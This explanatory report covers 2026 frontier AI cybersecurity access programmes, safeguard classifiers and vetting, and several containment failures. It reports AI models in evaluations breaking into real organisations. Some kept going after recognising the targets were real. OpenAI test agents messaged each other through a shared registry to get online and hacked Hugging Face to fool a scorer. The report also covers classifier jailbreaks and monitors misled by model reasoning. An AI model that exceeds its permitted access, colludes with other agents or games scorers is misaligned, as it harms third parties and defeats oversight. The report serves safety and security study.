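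The company had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The company wanted defenders to find such flaws before attackers had similar models. In June, it expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked.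 For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

This criterion puts scarce access where a flaw would do the most damage, and a large vendor that fixes its software protects all its customers. But it leaves out nearly everyone else who defends computers for a living. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, two hundred participants would be 0.1% of them.

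Organisations that were left out had to persuade the company to give them access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. If defenders have a head start of 6 to 12 months, a two-month wait uses up a sixth to a third of it.

However, wider access might not have made software proportionally safer. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be verifying, disclosing and fixing them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected attackers to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. An extra partner that can fix its own software is therefore worth more than one that only reports flaws to overworked volunteers.

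### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and anyone could buy Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that nine weeks earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient to release such a model publicly.

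Fable 5's safeguard classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argued that users would much prefer this fallback to a refusal. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, customers can also have Fable 5 refuse instead.

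Anthropic reported in Fable 5's system card that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8. The restriction therefore withholds only the capability that Fable 5 adds to the tools people can already use.

Anthropic can also lift the safeguards separately. It planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards, so that a vaccine researcher would not also get a tool for breaking into networks.

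The arrangement depends on the classifiers working against people who try to defeat them. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a prompt that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic therefore stores all traffic on these models for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests but gives business customers less privacy.

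### How a safety margin works

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cyber classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous requests, such as one to find a vulnerability, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

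A classifier might give each request a risk score from 0 to 100. If the developer blocks everything above 60, a harmful request that the classifier mistakenly scores at 50 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch that request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60.

The margin also makes a partial jailbreak less useful. Suppose unusual wording lowers a request's score by 20 points. A harmful request that would have scored 75 now scores 55, which gets past a line at 60 but not one at 30. With the lower line, the wording mostly unlocks requests that were harmless.

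Anthropic thinks this is what happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

After the US government responded to the Amazon report with export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though attackers could get what it blocks from several other models.

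### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Almost all of the sessions that triggered them were probably harmless, because so few people use the model to do harm.

Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
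|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 49,995 | 50,094 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 949,905 | 949,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged session in 500 is malicious, even though the classifier makes few mistakes on malicious or harmless sessions. This assumes that 100 of the million sessions are malicious. If 1,000 were, about one flagged session in 51 would be malicious. Reducing false alarms helps more. With 100 malicious sessions, if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, about one flagged session in 11 would be malicious.

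A flag is therefore very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. If each session came from a different person, a developer that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 505 harmless users for every malicious one.

Sending those sessions to a weaker model is easier to justify than refusing them because each false alarm costs the user less. If a fallback costs a harmless user $1 in lost time, the classifier is worth having if stopping a malicious session prevents more than about $505 of harm on average. If a refusal costs the same user $20, the threshold is about $10,100. Both amounts are small compared with the damage from a serious cyberattack, but many malicious users could not have carried one out anyway.

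A determined attacker can also keep trying. If the classifier misses 1% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. This is a good reason to keep records, since 68 blocked requests from one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag.

The average also doesn't show which users are interrupted. A 5% rate could mean that everyone gets a fallback occasionally, or that a small group gets one almost every time, as biologists using Fable 5 did in June.

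### The block on biology

Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. It had judged in the system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company couldn't easily block only the dangerous work. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous project look like legitimate research of this kind. Anthropic's alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better classifier.

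Anthropic released the better classifier on 7 August. It had rewritten the rules that define blocked and allowed content, consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If biology had caused 20,000 of the 50,094 flags in the example above, the update would have removed 17,000 of them. Only about one in 334 of the remaining flagged sessions would be malicious.

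The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so it remained unsuitable for professional research. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier still generally triggered for harmful content, but the company gave no rate of missed harmful requests alongside the 85%, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

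False positives may also fall because the developer changes what it counts as dangerous. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that new cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. This was partly because the company now allowed the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. In June, it had treated finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it on purpose. Some of the 60% reduction therefore came from the policy change rather than from any improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

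### Restrictions that users could not see

Fable 5 also restricted requests about developing frontier AI models, at first without notifying the users who made them. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the model would help less effectively with such requests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that two days after the launch, following an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they do in cybersecurity and biology.

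Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a developer has to spend time making it robust before release. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and the company expected it to produce very few false positives.

Hiding a restriction causes problems even when false positives are rare. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the idea failed or the restriction weakened the answer, and might abandon good work. An outside tester could underestimate the model's capabilities and recommend too low a class. People who don't know that a safeguard has affected them can't report the mistake, so the developer doesn't get the complaints it needs to find false positives.

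Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions. Making the restrictions visible doesn't answer that objection. Anthropic competes with some of the people whose requests they block or limit, so outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence that those requests are dangerous.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI relies more on approving users. On 10 August 2026 it divided Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for customers whose authorised work includes developing exploits or simulating attacks.

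The tiers removed different layers of protection. For ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, an outer system screens cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI has also trained the model itself to refuse some of them. The Blue tier removed the outer screening for that model. The Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. For requests of this kind, nearly all the restriction came from the model's own training. The test left out the routine defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for that work. *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says TechRadar could not independently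 verify the figures.

Since then, OpenAI has required a higher level of approval for its stronger models. The table shows the terms on OpenAI's help pages in late November.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only if the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
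| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A defender with Blue approval could use GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer refusals but would face the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red approval.

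OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of Red customers and planned to offer it to all Red customers within weeks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. At the end of the month, customers still needed separate approval and a security set-up that OpenAI had verified. Shao adds that Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

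A model trained to refuse less is more dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone who steals a Red account gets a model that completes almost everything, without the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol that they would still have to get past on a Blue account. OpenAI therefore made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September. It also monitors use and requires legal attestations.

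### What applicants have to prove

OpenAI publishes only general criteria for Daybreak. Its reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic is more specific. In October 2026 it introduced three tiers that cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table gives the main terms as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

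| Tier | Work allowed | Main evidence required | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Proof of identity and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Proof of an established security programme or testing business | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
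| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can get Red Team Access. It must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, publish information about its services and supply a recent report or client reference. Every tier bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

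Anthropic has also published reasons for turning organisations away. It considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, together with the US government. Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked in the spring, move into this tier without fresh approval for current models, while newcomers have to prove that they need the access.

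Much of this evidence comes from applicants themselves, who attest that they use secure logins and, for the two higher tiers, that they run background checks. Anthropic can later remove a customer for a false attestation, but it may not identify a dishonest applicant before granting access.

In the earlier example, one session in 10,000 is malicious. Suppose everyone applies for access, each person accounts for one session, and reviewers approve 95% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. About one approved session in 190,000 would then be malicious. This nineteenfold reduction from vetting is the main argument for giving approved users looser safeguards.

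However, malicious people have a stronger reason to apply than most. If they are ten times as common among applicants as among the public, about one approved session in 19,000 is malicious, which is about half the public rate. A less restricted model could easily make each of those sessions more than twice as harmful. Vetting therefore has to make up for both the model's extra capability and the higher share of malicious applicants.

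### Who should assign the tiers

Under both programmes, the company that sells the model decides who qualifies. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and govern access to them.

The scheme has three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers systems with deliberately limited abilities, which people could use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" is for research and business, with identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use "Full-Scale Frontier AI", through a service that records what they do and can end their access.

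An assessor would rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record, and the highest rating would determine which of these tiers it belongs in. For example, an educational assistant might contain no dangerous knowledge but act for long periods with authority over outside accounts. Its autonomy would push it towards the top tier, and the developer could not lower the tier by pointing to its educational purpose.

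Setting a system's tier by its highest score in any of the four areas stops a low score in one area from cancelling a dangerous score in another, but it makes over-classification more likely. If an assessor has a 10% chance of scoring each area too high, and the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one score is too high, and a single such error can put the system in too high a tier.

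Toh and Jain's proposal also covers how to sort systems in more detail than how to sort people. They would grant frontier access according to legitimate need and organisational responsibility, but they don't specify what evidence a three-person security firm should provide. An independent body would probably write a list similar to Anthropic's, with the advantage of having no customers of its own to favour.

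### The complaint that only honest users are held back

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Biologists had a similar complaint. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered credits to academic researchers but still limited those in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. Some security researchers also objected to OpenAI's limits because attackers can use open-weight models instead.

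The developers largely accept that their restrictions hold back honest users. OpenAI presented Daybreak as the fix for safeguards that block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic accepted false positives in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. It has since introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists looser biology safeguards.

Whether attackers can get around the restriction depends on how good their alternatives are. If an unrestricted model elsewhere is nearly as capable, blocking Fable 5 prevents little harm, but defenders can often use that model too, and then the block barely hinders them. If the alternatives are much worse, the block hinders both attackers and defenders a great deal.

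Restrictions may still hurt defenders more than attackers. Contracts or company rules may forbid a hospital's security team to run a model with its safeguards removed, while a criminal has no such rules to follow. A defender also has to find most of the serious flaws in a system, while an attacker may need only one, so the same loss of ability can hurt the defender more.

These differences are a good reason to approve defenders quickly, which restores their access without restoring attackers' access. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would resolve much of the complaint if the company meets it. In December, however, high demand meant that its reviews for Red Team Access, which covers the work that safeguards block most often, were taking longer than the promised two weeks.

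## Keeping a restricted system separate on shared infrastructure

Vetting customers protects a restricted model only if nobody else can reach it. The developer also has to stop the model from reaching systems outside its test environment, and stop its abilities from spreading through the text and code it produces.

Even small gaps in the separation matter, because in the earlier comparison of class and conduct rules, a ban on a whole class became the worse policy once about 3.5% of the harm leaked past it. The risk also grows with the number of routes out of the restricted model. If there are five, and the barrier on each has an independent 4% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%.

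### What restricted and unrestricted systems share

Restricted systems usually share some infrastructure with unrestricted ones. The table lists what they are most likely to share, including a package registry, a store from which programs download ready-made software components.

| Shared resource | Why developers share it | How the restriction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors and contractors | They supply staff, data and tests that the developer lacks | Someone with legitimate access passes it on, or a vendor makes a mistake |
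| Test environments | Realistic ones are expensive to build | A model reaches real systems from an environment that should be sealed |
| Networks and package registries | AI agents need software to do their work | A service that every agent can reach becomes a route to the internet |
| Accounts and logins | One login for many jobs is easier to manage | Whoever uses the login gets all its permissions, and nobody can tell who it was |
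| Outputs | Users and other models need the answers | A weaker model copies what the restricted one worked out |

### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing a Bloomberg News investigation. The group gathers information about unreleased models and communicates through a private Discord channel.

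The group gained access through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that one member reportedly worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. If this is right, a breach at one outside company helped the group exploit a weakness at another.

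The known consequences are mild. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its core systems. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access to the model. The evidence that it did nothing harmful is weaker because it seems to come largely from the group itself.

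David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports his view. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of passing it on, there is an 86% chance that at least one does. Better screening that halved each person's chance would only reduce the chance of a leak to 63%. A developer that shares a model this widely therefore needs a way to notice unapproved users as well as choose approved ones. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the ease of this leak is weak evidence for that.

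### Claude models enter real organisations during tests

In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems without permission.

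In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of them to reach it.

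The three models behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, but it kept going.
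- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. The model had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model**, the newest of the three, broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

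Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped. It later revised this judgement. In a longer assessment, it reran the models from various points in the original transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may originally have stopped by luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the evidence that the target was real was clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

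Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. This matters for separation because a developer can't rely on a model to recognise the edge of its test environment and stop there.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. It has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for its own investigation, which is a useful check because Anthropic's search relied on its own model.

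Such rare events are easy to miss. The six runs in the first review were about one in 23,500. A tester who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six, and reading 10% would have raised this to 47%. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had ended.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

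The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's test environment, which OpenAI (2026) described in its first public account as highly isolated. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software from OpenAI's internal package registry. OpenAI had given many jobs the same login for this registry, according to its August technical report.

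The agents used the registry to leave messages for one another and then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

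Impossible tasks seem to have prompted much of this. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's exposed credentials to enter accounts on several outside services. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

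An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack on Hugging Face's servers that the research model had worked out. Another took a credential from the message board and used it to read protected data. Because a released model could use a more capable model's discoveries, testing GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have underestimated what it could do on that network.

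According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents getting online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The registry crashed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the registry, closed the flaws they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were online again the next day.

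According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not understand at the time how significant the message board was. Different teams had seen the unauthorised messages, the network alarm and the crash, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected the three.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert on 19 July about activity on OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to connect the break-in with its agents the next day. Also on 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator control of the registry using secrets that earlier agents had left there. Shared storage can therefore undermine separation between tests run days apart, unless the developer clears it after each test.

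Wijk and colleagues could examine over a thousand transcripts, but they had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they noted. They did not investigate how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. That account comes from the company, and it is probably reliable on the main points because it is embarrassing to OpenAI.

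### One evaluator serving several developers

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta said a configuration error by Irregular had given the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it changed the other company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it authorises tests with weaker safeguards. The office treated separation as Meta's responsibility even where a supplier made the mistake.

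Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got online and compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The OpenAI case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Irregular said that it had no current open issues and emphasised that no model had escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment). That is a fair description of the cause, but the outside organisations were still broken into.

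Sharing a supplier makes apparently independent schemes fail together. Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance per year of testing a model in an environment that is wrongly connected to the internet. If each uses a different supplier and the errors are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they all use one supplier and a single error affects every customer, the probability is one in 20. The expected number of failures is 0.15 a year in both cases, but the shared supplier makes a year with three failures 400 times as likely.

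A shared supplier also has advantages, because it learns from testing many models and one repair can protect all its customers. Irregular has since cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing models. But customers benefit from each other's discoveries only if someone shares them. The earliest known Claude incident dates from January, and Anthropic didn't notify Irregular of any of the Claude incidents until 27 July.

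The same mistake could also lead developers to put models in the wrong class. A model that can get online during a supposedly sealed test might look up the answers and score too high. If several developers rely on one evaluator, they could all misclassify their models for the same reason.

### Why testing creates leaks

Except for the outsiders' access to Mythos Preview, all these leaks began during evaluations with safeguards turned off. Testers turn them off to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A model may therefore be most dangerous while its developer is testing it.

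Repeating tests adds to the risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators run cyber tests many thousands of times, and the tests reward models for persistence and finding ways around obstacles. If one run in 23,500 ends in a break-in, 10,000 runs have about a 35% chance of producing at least one.

Basing the level of isolation on a model's class also creates a timing problem, because the developer needs the isolation in place before it runs the test that reveals the class. The safest approach is to isolate each new model as if it belonged to the highest class it might plausibly reach, but this can delay work. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI kept a significant number of its workloads paused until it could move them to stricter environments.

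Some tests need internet access to be realistic. In its July exercise, for example, AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so their misconduct was not a failure of isolation. Without a sealed environment as a backup, an evaluator has to rely on monitoring and clear instructions.

### Copying a capability without a break-in

Any customer who can collect enough of a restricted model's answers can copy part of its ability by training another model on them, which is called distillation. The customer doesn't have to break into anything, and the original weights never leave the company that made them.

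Collecting the answers need not cost much. At the Glasswing price of $125 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $125,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions. Whether a million would be enough depends on the ability and on how good the second model already is. A customer could avoid attention by spreading the questions over many accounts. If the developer investigated any account that collected more than 20,000 answers a month, fifty accounts could still collect a million in that time.

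A model trained to copy another learns mainly from what the other model's answers demonstrate, so copying the ability to write exploits requires answers that contain exploits. Fable 5's fallback helps prevent this by withholding the stronger model's answers. Vetted customers with looser safeguards pose a greater risk because they can collect answers that the public can't, and could use them to train a copy that lacks the original's access rules.

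Developers' statements in 2026 show that they take this threat seriously, but not how often it happens. Anthropic built Fable 5 with a safeguard against distillation, which is evidence of concern but doesn't show that anyone had copied a model successfully. In its August report, OpenAI predicted that attackers would refine and distil groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. It considered such attacks a credible near-term threat, but did not support the prediction with an example.

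It is hard to prove that someone has distilled a model. The original developer can see who queried its model but not how they used the answers, and an outsider can test the new model but usually can't see its training data. The most convincing case would combine records of systematic questioning with a new model that repeated the original's unusual mistakes. High scores on the same benchmark would be much weaker evidence, because two developers can reach similar results independently.

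A company can also leak a restricted capability through distillation, if it uses a restricted model to train one that it plans to release. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack include testing the alignment of unreleased models that serve as teachers for others. To catch leaked capabilities, it would also need to test what each new model had learned from its teacher and classify the new model accordingly.

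### Checks that would have exposed the leaks sooner

Anthropic and OpenAI identified most of the missing checks themselves. The table's check for Mythos Preview is an inference from the reported cause.

| Leak | Time before the developer discovered it | Check that could have exposed it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' access to Mythos Preview | At most about two weeks | Comparing the people using the model with the list of approved users |
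| Claude models' break-ins | About three months for the earliest incident in the July report, and seven for the one found in August | Testing every route to the internet before the evaluation, and monitoring the logs during it |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Eleven days after agents got back online on 8 July | Stopping the tests after the June alarm, and monitoring the agents' reasoning |

Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's, so a test for internet access would presumably have prevented it too. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to normally run cyber tests without internet access and to verify this before each evaluation. It has also asked them to let the model try to escape under close supervision before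 the real test begins, so that people find the weaknesses first.

Two of the other rules address how the incidents started. Evaluators should confirm that every task has a solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions, for example by telling the model not to use the internet rather than that it has no access. If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

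Anthropic also built a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the test and alert a person. In later tests, the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But separate monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. That failure is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face attack.

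OpenAI removed the shared registry from the research environment and is adding two separate layers of network control for high-risk work, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to get an agent online. In June, the people on call let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

These changes had an early test on 20 September, when a model in training contacted a public chatbot. The alert came after 15 minutes, compared with 11 days in July. But OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the run, much longer than its new rule seems to allow.

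## Reviewing and lifting a restriction

A restriction that is right when imposed can be wrong a month later because the developer has added safeguards, testers have learned more, or attackers have found other tools. A scheme must therefore specify who may impose or lift a restriction, what evidence they need, how quickly they must decide, and where the developer can appeal. The US government had no precedent for any of this when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

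### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Export controls can apply inside the country because giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as a "deemed export".

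The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user of both models. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many companies build Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee who used the model indirectly, through an internal tool, could also put a company in breach.

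Much of the public account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which said officials were worried about the report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The administration also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). That would be an objection to the developer's conduct rather than to what the models could do.

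Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could reproduce the results. Besides its own models and OpenAI's, it tested Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was trying to get its products back on sale. But anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could easily check the claim by repeating the test.

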